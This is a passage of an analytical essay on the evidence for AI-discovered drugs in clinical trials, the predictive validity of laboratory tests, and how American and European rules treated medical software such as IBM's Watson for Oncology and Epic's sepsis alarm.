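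DSP-1181 shows that whether a drug passed Phase 1 can depend on how success is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes the drug as having had a favorable safety profile, whereas Endpoints News reported that it didn't meet the study's criteria. An analyst might record a success if the measure is safety, but would record a failure if the measure is moving on to Phase 2. The FDA's 70% is the share of drugs that moved on to Phase 2, so comparing it with the share of AI-discovered drugs that were safe would bias the result in AI's favor.

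Phase 2 success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how success is defined. The best-known Phase 2 trials, of rentosertib, REC-994 and BEN-2293, all met their safety goals, which would make three successes out of three, but at most one of the drugs helped patients. REC-994 could even have been reclassified from a success to a failure when Recursion dropped it.

Companies also drop drugs to save money. Bristol Myers Squibb ended work on EXS4318, a compound from Exscientia, during a $1.5 billion cost-cutting drive in October 2025. Absci, another AI drug company, stopped funding its bowel disease antibody ABS-101 and looked for a partner after early data showed that the antibody lasted longer in the body than older rivals. Counting these drugs as scientific failures would be unfair, but excluding every drug whose maker cites money would make the success rate look too high. BergenBio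 said it had no financial justification for continuing with its cancer drug bemcentinib, but by then none of the ten lung cancer patients it could evaluate had responded.

### Which results reach the analyst

The intervals above account only for chance. They are valid only if the 24 and the 10 drugs are a fair sample of AI-discovered drugs, but *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the sample is not fair.

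Companies publicize successes more than failures, and leave some failures unreported. If three more drugs had failed Phase 1 without being disclosed, the success rate would be 21 of 27, or 78%, with an interval from 59% to 89%. That interval overlaps the historical range of 40% to 65%, so the lead would no longer be clear. Conventional drug companies also leave failures unreported, so the historical rates may be too high as well, but a few missing results matter much more in a sample of 24.

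The choice of projects can also raise the Phase 1 rate. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The 75 compounds also included vaccines, antibodies and existing drugs with a new use. If people have already taken a compound safely, the software deserves little credit when it passes another safety trial. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with conventional drugs of the same type and with equally familiar targets, but ten or 24 drugs are too few to divide up that way.

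The analysis came from researchers at Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. On the firm's website, Jayanth writes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that the results "paint an intriguing picture for the future of R&D". The firm's ties to the industry are no reason to think the researchers miscounted, and they reported the disappointing Phase 2 figure along with the flattering one. But the firm decided which drugs to include and what to call a success, and those decisions matter when there are so few drugs. Reclassifying a single drug changes the Phase 2 rate by ten percentage points.

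The success rates may understate what current systems can do. The number of AI-discovered drugs entering trials was growing by more than 60% a year, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, so most of them were too new to have results by 2023. The available results came from the oldest projects, and the software has improved a great deal since. It will take years of trials to find out whether current systems do better.

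### The counts of 2025 and 2026

A newer analysis, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), also counted drug by drug. It covers all diseases, not only cancer, and has data up to December 1, 2025. IntuitionLabs sets it beside a figure from the tracking site Medspark:

| Count | Date | Entered human trials | Completed Phase 1 | Completed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
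| Jayatunga and colleagues | End of 2023 | 75 | 24 | 10 |
| ASCO analysis | December 2025 | 117 | 60 | 8 |
| Medspark | Early 2026 | Over 173 | Not given | Not given |

The total number of drugs that have completed Phase 2 can't fall, so the counts of ten in 2023 and eight in 2025 must come from different lists. The labels don't explain the difference. The ASCO analysis counts "AI-enabled" drugs, a term broad enough to include drugs for which machine learning was used only to plan a trial. Medspark's total is larger, even though it counts "AI-designed" programs, which sounds like a much narrower category.

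Medspark also reports that its total rose sevenfold in just over two years, from about two dozen in late 2023. But Jayatunga and colleagues found 67 compounds still in trials in 2023, and from that starting point the increase is about two and a half times. Two dozen is the number that had completed Phase 1 by then, so Medspark may have mistaken that count for the number in trials.

The eight drugs' 6.8% share of the ASCO total isn't a success rate, because the other 109 include drugs that haven't had time to finish testing. The figures IntuitionLabs quotes can't update the four-out-of-ten result either, because they count completed trials, whether or not they succeeded. If AI had raised the Phase 2 success rate from 33% to 50%, analysts would need results from roughly 60 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, but they had only eight on the ASCO count.

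### No approval yet

By December 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug generally called AI-discovered. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked on November 18, lists none. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine would count under a loose enough definition.

Zasocitinib is the closest of the three to approval. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, headlines will probably call it the first approved AI drug, although the company that discovered it objects to that description. GB-0895 should have its main Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029, and rentosertib, the only one of the three that fits the strictest definition of "AI-discovered", in late 2029.

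## How well a laboratory measure predicts the result in patients

AI-discovered drugs seem to have passed Phase 1 trials more often than other drugs, but they have shown no clear advantage in Phase 2. One explanation is that the software learned from laboratory measurements, many of which are poor predictors of what happens in patients.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a chemist tests compounds on lung cancer cells in a dish. One compound kills the cells in all six repeats of the experiment by cutting off a nutrient. In a patient, the tumor gets the nutrient from the blood in another form and keeps growing. The chemist's result is **reproducible**, but it doesn't predict the compound's effect in patients.

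**Predictive validity** is how closely a laboratory measure's results track the results in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define it by imagining that a laboratory test and a clinical trial both score the same very large set of compounds. A test with high predictive validity would rank the compounds in nearly the same order as the trial. They measure it as a correlation, *r*, which is 1 for a test that predicts the trial perfectly and 0 for one that doesn't predict it at all.

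Repeating an experiment improves its reproducibility much more than its ability to predict the result in patients. A compound's score has three parts: its true effect in patients, an effect specific to that laboratory test, and random noise. If, for example, these had variances (a measure of spread) of 1, 9 and 6, two single runs would correlate with each other at 10/16, or 0.63, and a single run would correlate with the true effect at 1/√16, or 0.25.

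If the chemist averages six runs, the variance of the noise falls from 6 to 1. Two such averages correlate with each other at 10/11, or 0.91, which looks like excellent laboratory work. But each average correlates with the true effect at only 1/√11, or 0.30. More repeats cannot raise that correlation above 0.32, because the laboratory-only effect is the same in every run.

Animal tests have the same weakness. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomized trials in people. It reports no evidence that animal results carry over for stroke, despite massive investment. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* reports that the two mouse models researchers use most for Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients.

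### A better test or a bigger search

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though the tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley argue that small losses in predictive validity could have canceled out gains of that size.

In a simplified version of the arithmetic, a company screens *N* possible painkillers in the laboratory and tests the one with the best score in patients. Scores and true effects are both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Both follow bell curves, and the expected true effect rises in a straight line with the score (a joint normal distribution). A candidate with score *s* then has an expected true effect of *r* × *s*, where *r* is the correlation between scores and true effects.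 If *r* is 0.5, a compound that scores two standard deviations above average in the laboratory should be about one above average in patients.

Write *m*(*N*) for the average top score among *N* random draws from a bell curve. Then:

expected true effect of the winner = *r* × *m*(*N*)

| Candidates screened | Average top score | True effect if *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.4 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
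| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

With 100 candidates and a test whose *r* is 0.5, the top scorer's expected true effect is 1.25 standard deviations above the average candidate's. With 10,000 candidates and a test whose *r* is 0.3, it is 1.16. If one standard deviation equals four points on a 100-point pain scale, those advantages are 5.0 and 4.6 points. The large screen would need about 40,000 candidates to match the small one, because the top score rises very slowly with the number of candidates, while the expected effect rises in proportion to *r*.

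Scannell and Bosley's own model estimates something slightly different, the chance that a candidate that passes the laboratory test will succeed later. Over much of the range they examined, raising *r* by 0.1 improved that chance more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When *r* was very low, screening more candidates hardly helped.

Several weaker tests are an inefficient substitute for one good test. In one example, a tenth of candidates were good enough to succeed. A single test whose correlation (*r*) with results in patients was 0.9 found one of them for every 14 candidates screened, while three tests in a row with an *r* of 0.6 needed 70. An extra test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test but predicts results in patients poorly.

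### Where the arithmetic fails

Which screen does better depends partly on what counts as success. Companies need a drug that meets some threshold, such as beating the existing treatment, and a good average is not enough. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average candidate, the small screen's winner meets it about 20% of the time and the large screen's about 19%. At three standard deviations, the chances are about 2.5% and 2.7%, so the large screen is slightly ahead. The better test's advantage in this example is therefore narrow, although it used a hundredth of the candidates.

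The real effects of compounds may not follow a bell curve. If a few compounds are far better than a bell curve would predict, a bigger search is worth more, provided the test can recognize them. The relationship between laboratory score and result in patients may also stop being a straight line at the highest scores. The compounds that bind most tightly are often greasy and hard for the body to absorb, so they could do worse in patients than the formula predicts. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often, but not always, similar.

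The formula also treats candidates as independent draws. A library of 10,000 compounds may consist of 100 families of near-copies, which would give it much less variety than 10,000 independent draws.

The biggest problem is that hardly anyone knows *r*. To measure it, researchers would have to give many candidates to patients, including ones that did badly in the laboratory. Suppose doctors have tested 20 drugs for a disease, and the laboratory scores correlate with the clinical results at 0.5. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. Showing that a test's *r* was 0.5 rather than 0.4 would take around 500 drugs. Scannell and Bosley admit that for a new screening technology or animal model, the figure is "an educated guess at best". Managers can count compounds tested per week exactly, which may be one reason they have focused on throughput.

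Their explanation for the long decline is also a hypothesis. They suggest that good tests fall out of use because they lead to effective drugs, and companies then move on to diseases that lack a good test. Bad tests stay in use for those diseases because nothing better exists. This fits the slow progress against Alzheimer's disease, but nobody can check it directly without knowing the predictive validity of past tests. Existing drugs also make it harder for a new one to be worth developing, whatever tests its makers use.

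### A ligand is not a drug

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Scannell, applies the same reasoning to AI. According to Shaywitz, another co-author, it finds the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited".

A **ligand** is a molecule that binds to a target. Public databases hold more than a million ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug must also dissolve, reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, leave other proteins mostly alone and improve the patient's condition. Most AI work has gone into finding ligands because chemists have large tables of binding measurements that a model can learn from.

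The other properties are harder to learn because the measurements depend on the cells, dose and laboratory that produced them. This Week in Cheminformatics' *Thirty Three*, a newsletter summary of the Perspective, reports, for example, that four common data sets on how the body absorbs and disposes of drugs share only 0.1% of their compounds. A model trained on all four may learn about absorption from one kind of compound and about breakdown from another.

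The Perspective's supplement describes a shortcut like the ones in COVID-19 X-rays. In a 2006 study that Bender co-wrote, pieces of sugar rings ranked highest among the features that distinguish bitter compounds from others. Bitter compounds often come from plants, and plants often attach sugars to their compounds, so the rings mostly indicated where the compounds came from. A chemist can easily spot that error, but many biases in chemical data are harder to see.

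### Where an improvement is worth most

Shaywitz reports that the Perspective modeled equivalent improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and that better odds in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, mattered most. A rough calculation with invented rates shows why Phase 2 stands out. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 50% pass it, 30% of those pass Phase 2 and 60% of those pass Phase 3, leaving nine drugs. Raising the pass rate by ten percentage points would leave 10.8 drugs if the gain came in Phase 1, 12 in Phase 2 and 10.5 in Phase 3. Ten points may be harder to gain in Phase 2 than elsewhere, though.

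Szalay, in an essay for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. Szalay makes an exception for the earliest steps, where doing fewer experiments saves more money than failing less often. AI that only speeds up chemistry can therefore still pay for itself. But if it sends more candidates into the same trials, they will queue there, which Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares to sports cars waiting behind a single toll booth.

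Nimbus, the company that discovered the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, recently built a model of its compounds' acidity in nine days to fix a design problem. But its chief executive writes in Kazimi (2026), *Evolving Drug Discovery*, that better decisions and better molecules may matter more than a faster start, because early discovery takes only about four years of the decade or more needed to develop a drug.

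### Validating the model and validating the process

The Perspective also distinguishes model validation, which checks how accurately a model predicts, from process validation, which checks whether using the model leads to better decisions. Two models with the same overall accuracy can be useful for different tasks.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 compounds are worth developing. Model A ranks eight of the good ones first through eighth and the other two at the very bottom. Model B ranks all ten good ones together, just below 198 bad ones. Both have an AUC of 0.80. If chemists can make only 20 compounds, model A's top 20 include eight good ones and model B's include none. If they instead want to discard the 792 lowest-ranked compounds, they lose no good ones with model B and two with model A.

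Neither result shows that the project will go better, just as an accurate sepsis alarm doesn't necessarily save lives. The chemists might have picked the same eight compounds unaided, ignored the ranking, or been working on the wrong target from the start. To validate the process, a company would have to find out whether the model changed which experiments the team ran or which weak programs the team ended, and whether those changes led to better drugs.

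### Why protein structure was a favorable problem

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, is the usual example of AI solving a hard problem in biology. But Shaywitz points out that predicting protein structure met three conditions that most of medicine doesn't: plenty of relevant data, a goal precise enough to optimize, and fast, trustworthy feedback.

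Decades of laboratory work had already established the shapes of many proteins, so researchers had a reference standard close to the truth. They could withhold some of these shapes, have the program predict them, and measure how far each predicted atom was from its known position.

Protein structure data also transfer between species, because a protein's shape evolves much more slowly than its sequence. According to Deep Phenotype, proteins that share as little as 20% to 25% of their sequence routinely fold the same way. A structure from a bacterium can therefore help predict one in a human. Alzheimer's disease doesn't carry over between species in the same way. Mice don't normally develop the protein deposits that characterize it, partly because their version of the protein differs from ours at three positions in its sequence.

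Deep Phenotype also compares the amounts of data. The database of AlphaFold's structures takes up one or two terabytes, while existing collections of data on single human cells take up 10 to 50 and are still far too small for a model to learn how cells work. The comparison is loose because the database's 214 million structures are AlphaFold's predictions, not the experimental results it learned from. There were far fewer of those results, which strengthens the point that the relevance of data matters more than its volume.

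Knowing a protein's correct shape can help a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but can't show whether blocking the protein will help the patient.

### The wrong locks

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, centers her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* on this question. She divides the work into finding the mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to the right patients. AI has advanced most in the second step, making the drug. She warns of building "better keys" for the "wrong locks", as quoted in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*.

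Her evidence starts with 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 54% failed, and 57% of the failures were due to lack of efficacy and 17% to safety. But a drug can lack efficacy even when its target is right, as Deep Phenotype acknowledges. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so the figures support her argument but don't prove it.

AstraZeneca also improved its success rate by gathering better evidence about each drug. It imposed stricter checks on its targets, on how much drug reached them and on which patients it enrolled. The share of its candidates that went on to complete Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed. The company attributed most of the remaining failures to a mistaken idea about the disease.

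Koller also argues that biologists have measured very little of what they would need to know. Switching off each of about 19,400 human genes in 500 cell types would take nearly 10 million experiments, even without varying the dose or the disease. Researchers have tried about 10,000 such changes in fewer than 100 cell types, most of them laboratory cell lines.

Her other concern is slow feedback. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but a company developing a drug for a slow disease may wait years to learn whether patients benefit. Deep Phenotype puts the time from choosing a compound to selling the drug at 108 months, 54 of which go to treating and watching patients in Phases 2 and 3. It assumes that AI could remove 40% to 60% of the administrative delay and some preclinical work, but none of those 54 months. That would save 12 to 19 months, or 11% to 17% of the total. This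 is the company's own estimate. Better early measures of benefit could also shorten the time spent treating and watching patients.

Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, since insitro sells its ability to find the right targets. Zasocitinib is a partial counterexample, because it beat an older drug by being a better molecule for a known target. Better molecules are most valuable when someone has already found the right target, and companies seem to know this, since about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets.

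### Raising predictive validity

Genetics offers the strongest evidence that companies can choose targets better. If people born with a weak version of a gene seldom get a disease, they provide a kind of natural experiment, in humans instead of mice, in blocking the protein the gene encodes. Drugs whose targets had such genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, according to a 2024 analysis that Deep Phenotype cites. For diseases caused by a single gene, the figure was 3.7.

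Some of that advantage may be an artifact, because scientists look harder for genetic links to proteins that already interest drug makers. If 10% of unsupported drugs succeed, 26% of supported ones would, so nearly three in four would still fail. The genetic evidence did not come from AI, though software can help find and interpret it.

Some researchers also hope to simulate cells. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (2026), Anna Greka argues that predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing disturbance is the key to finding drug targets faster. Aviv Regev, who leads research at the drug company Genentech, told Scientific American that large data sets on human cells could support a "virtual cell" model (Nuwer, 2026, *Aviv Regev*).

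Results so far are mixed. A 2025 benchmark in Nature Methods tested five large models on predicting how cells respond to such disturbances, and simple linear formulas did as well, according to Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma*. Datasets have grown quickly since, and one 2026 collection covers 25.6 million cells in 16 different settings. A model trained on it could predict responses in a type of human immune cell absent from its training data, its developers report. But a cell's response may not predict a patient's, as with Recursion's REC-994.

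Researchers don't need to understand all of biology to make useful predictions. The blog Nintil says we are far from understanding it, "but that's okay". Koller thinks models of particular diseases will be enough. Shaywitz says an unexplained pattern can be useful if it reliably predicts what happens to patients. Under all three views, somebody still has to check the predictions against results in patients.

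Companies have less reason to pay for that checking than to develop a molecule they can patent and sell, because a better laboratory test also helps their competitors. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies may have to build such tests together. He also recalls that when he worked at Merck, it took a lot of work before a team would end a program because of a laboratory marker. Regulators ask for even more before they accept a marker as a trial endpoint.

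### Too little time, or too much promised

*AI is not yet driving drug development*, a Perspective by Primack and Rychlewski (2026), says that many defenders of AI had promised to shorten drug development, which weakens their possible defence that development is slow and the technology is young. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2.

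The promoters promised speed, so the wait is evidence against their promises. It is much weaker evidence against current software, because today's Phase 2 results come from older projects. Koller blames slow feedback for the lack of progress, and slow feedback also delays any evidence that the newer tools have helped.

At least one late-stage result is encouraging. Merck and Moderna use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumor, then make a treatment against them that patients take with Merck's existing drug Keytruda. The companies announced, in a release linked by Primack and Rychlewski, that a Phase 3 trial met its endpoints for survival without the cancer returning or spreading. The trial tested the whole treatment, so it doesn't show how much the AI's choice of targets contributed.

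## What had to be proved before sale

Merck and Moderna had to run that Phase 3 trial. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled human studies that a new drug works before selling it. IBM and Epic sold their software without showing that it helped patients.

The difference in what had to be proved before sale determined how many people were using a product when its weaknesses were found. Recursion gave up on REC-994 after a trial of 62 patients, all of whom had consented to take part. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021, when the Michigan researchers published their test. Scientific American reported that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology by September 2017. At that point, all but one of the studies of Watson had come from a paying customer, included IBM staff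 as authors, or both.

### Advice that a doctor can check

The FDA regulates much medical software as a device, the legal category that also covers pacemakers and scanners. Most devices face a lighter test than drugs. Their makers usually show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a trial in patients.

In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the device category altogether, as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

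- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis alarm doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA lists software that analyzes patient information to warn of sepsis among its examples of devices, partly because staff in an emergency have too little time to check the basis for the warning. But FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, and Epic's model was in hundreds of hospitals before the agency published its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022.

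Watson is a less clear case. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs, provided the doctor also gets the studies behind the ranking, the reason for the order and the warnings on the drugs' labels. Watson attached studies, but its rankings came from the doctors who trained it, and Taewoo Kang, the South Korean surgeon, couldn't find out why it had suggested a taxane. On that evidence, it would probably have counted as a device.

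IBM could have fixed that without improving the advice. The FDA accepts an expert panel as a basis for recommendations, so IBM could have done much to meet the fourth condition by stating plainly that one or two New York specialists had chosen the answers for each cancer. The agency also recommends describing any validation studies but sets no minimum score for them, so IBM could have described its concordance results.

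The FDA loosened its rules on January 6, 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. Critics of the old guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software otherwise qualifies. It also dropped a statement that any software giving a risk score for a specific disease is a device.

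Some of the FDA's new boundaries are unclear. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go on sale without review, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA didn't explain where the boundary falls between the two. The two lawyers welcome parts of the change, but they note that the agency skipped public comment and question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

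A day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). On January 29 the agency reissued the decision-support guidance with a minor correction.

### The label inside the record system

A separate American rule covers predictive tools in patient record systems, whether or not they are medical devices. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

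Since January 2025, a certified system that offers a tool such as a sepsis alert has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who funded it, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The developer also has to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. Like a nutrition label, the information can be unfavorable, so a developer could meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that a model performed badly.

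On October 28, 2026, ONC published a rule that removes both duties. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and developers still have to supply the label until then. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the label, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The government expects the whole rule, which also cuts many other requirements, to save $1.55 billion.

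Most of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were the hospital committees that choose software, not bedside doctors. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It is fair to expect a label to have demonstrated clinical utility, but the rule never required that of the predictive tools the label described.

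### Europe

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to review the maker's evidence before sale. If a wrong decision could kill a patient, the software is in class III, the highest, and the maker generally has to study it in patients, though the study need not be randomized.

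On a strict reading of the current European rules, a cancer adviser like Watson might be placed in class III. For most of Watson's time on the market, the older rules applied, which let makers of most stand-alone software certify it themselves.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI in medical devices that need independent review, but these duties don't yet apply. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. A month later it also proposed relaxing the device regulation, including how it classifies software.

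### Would drug-style rules have caught the problems?

Pilar Ossorio, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that a company should have to prove that a product like Watson is safe and effective before selling it. The case for such a rule depends on whether the companies' claims were testable, whether tests would have shown if they were true, and whether waiting for the results would have done less harm than selling without them.

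Epic's claim was easy to test. The Michigan researchers used 11 months of ordinary hospital records, and Epic could have run its model silently in a few outside hospitals before releasing it. Watson was harder to test because IBM promised so many things, from saving time to spreading expertise. Still, the 1979 test of MYCIN had shown how to compare a program's treatment advice with a specialist's.

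One objection is that software changes. A drug that passes its trial is the same molecule ten years later, but IBM released 11 versions of Watson in one year. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, said the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within one week. The version tested in a two-year trial might have been replaced before the trial ended.

That's a good argument against repeating a full trial for every update, but a weaker defense of these two products, whose main flaws lasted through many updates. Epic's first version used the same weights in every hospital from 2018 on, and a handful of doctors were still training Watson in mid-2017. Since late 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a device maker doesn't need new permission for each one.

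A successful test at one hospital wouldn't have proved that a product would work at another, because results vary between hospitals. Epic's second version needed very different thresholds at Michigan and at Emory in Atlanta, and Watson's agreement with doctors varied widely between countries. A buyer can learn more from a failure. If an alarm's rankings of patients before doctors start treatment are no better than chance at one large hospital, its seller needs to explain why it would do better anywhere else.

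The bigger problem is that regulators may ask for the wrong test. Computer-aided detection for mammograms passed FDA review and still disappointed in practice. If regulators had accepted concordance (agreement with doctors' recommendations) as proof, Watson would have passed with 93%. Measuring deaths avoids this problem, but a trial able to detect a modest drop in sepsis deaths would need tens of thousands of septic patients. Drug-style rules would probably have kept the first version of Epic's sepsis alert off the market, since a simple accuracy test was enough to expose its flaws, but the much better second version might still be waiting for approval.

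The harm from delaying a sale depends on how likely the product is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good alarm prevents 100 deaths a year and a bad one causes 10, through needless drugs and distracted staff. Suppose also that a trial delays the sale by two years, and that without a trial, hospitals use a bad alarm for eight years before dropping it.

| Chance that the alarm is good | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths a trial prevents |
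|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 72 |
| 20% | 40 | 64 |
| 30% | 60 | 56 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 |

In general, if *p* is the chance that the product works, *B* the lives a good one saves each year, *T* the delay, *H* the lives a bad one costs each year and *Y* the years it would stay in use, a trial is worth the wait when:

*p* × *B* × *T* < (1 − *p*) × *H* × *Y*

With these numbers, the break-even point is about 29%. The usual approval rate for drugs, 5% to 10%, is well below that. Nobody has a comparable figure for medical software. Eight years is a plausible guess for *Y*, because many hospitals were still using Epic's first version seven years after its release.

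The case for drug-style rules is weakest on the harm, *H*. The internal documents that STAT obtained mention no patient whom Watson hurt, and no study has measured whether Epic's alarm led to deaths. Outsiders mostly documented wasted money and attention. Some places, such as the Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, might also have lost something if they had had to wait for proof.

A middle course would have avoided most of the delay. A company could test its model silently at several hospitals, scoring it only on the hours before doctors act. If the model passed, hospitals could switch it on ward by ward in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their simple alarm, and collect evidence as they went.

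### Parachutes

Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM, disagreed that the company should have had to run a trial before selling Watson. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked STAT. He said there had not, because their value is intuitively obvious, and that bringing the best information to medical decisions was also "a no-brainer". Doctors know the comparison well. In 2003 the BMJ printed a mock review that searched for randomized trials of parachutes and found none.

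Norden had a point about medicine in general, since doctors rely on many practices that no trial has tested. His comparison also suits some decision-support software. For example, nobody needs a trial to see the value of warning a doctor that a patient is allergic to a prescribed drug, and the FDA exempts such warnings.

The parachute comparison doesn't suit Watson, because a parachute saves nearly everyone who uses one, and everyone knows that jumping without one is almost always fatal. A cancer patient without Watson still has an oncologist. If Watson's advice raised two-year survival from 60% to 62%, that would be a real achievement, but no doctor could notice it from experience, and a randomized trial would need about 9,300 patients in each group to detect it reliably.

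Norden also assumed that Watson supplied the best information, which was the point in dispute. According to STAT, he had told IBM's managers in a June 2017 presentation that the system was unlikely to improve compliance with guidelines, costs or measures of quality, and had warned them against a rigorous study. Parachute makers do test their products, by dropping them with weights and dummies, and nobody worries that a parachute will make little difference.

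### Why nobody had to find out

Norden's warning made commercial sense. A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until its trials succeed, whereas IBM was already selling Watson. A good trial result might have won it some more customers, but a bad one could have ended the product. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on AI in healthcare, said a trial that found only a marginal benefit would be "really bad news to the whole IBM". Neither American nor South Korean regulators required a trial.

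IBM also needed something to sell, because its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. It saw healthcare as a $200 billion market, and Watson Health employed 7,000 people.

Hospitals had their own reasons to buy without proof. The doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida who told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" said it had also hoped IBM would achieve its vision. Marketing required only that Watson be famous. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, thought AI was coming to every field of medicine anyway, so a hospital might as well start early. But a Dutch company working with IBM to bring Watson to hospitals in the Netherlands said it wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking and didn't care about concordance. In 2018 it judged that Watson wasn't good enough yet.

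With sepsis, the pressure came from the federal government, which judges hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to Michigan Medicine. The 56% of American hospitals and health systems that already used Epic's software could easily buy its sepsis alarm too. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, doubted that the model could improve a hospital's scores. Direct payment can spread a product even faster, as Medicare's payments for computer-aided detection did.

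Secrecy made all of this easier. Epic's model was proprietary, so outsiders could judge it only by collecting its scores at a hospital that already used it. Singh called for more regulation and for open models that any researcher can test, but American rules are moving the other way. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the FDA asks for less detail about how an algorithm works in its 2026 guidance than it did in 2022, a change they expect companies with proprietary technology to welcome. Once ONC drops its label, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested its model will have to make that disclosure a term of the contract.

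Records from a Medicare pilot show how often human reviewers overturned an AI's decisions. In six states, Medicare uses AI from outside companies to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments, and the companies earn a share of what it saves on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%, Nonalgorithmic reports. The public learned this only because the government had recorded every reversal and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, forced it to release the records.

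## Whether a machine's claim can be validated when nobody knows the answer

Testing before sale only makes sense if somebody can find out whether a product works. A skeptic can doubt that this is possible for the claims people most want from AI, such as a treatment that no doctor has thought of. The argument goes like this:

1. To validate a claim, people have to compare it with something more trustworthy than its source.
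2. When a machine proposes a new treatment, nothing more trustworthy exists, because nobody knows yet whether the treatment works.
3. People can therefore only take the claim on trust or judge it by proxies.

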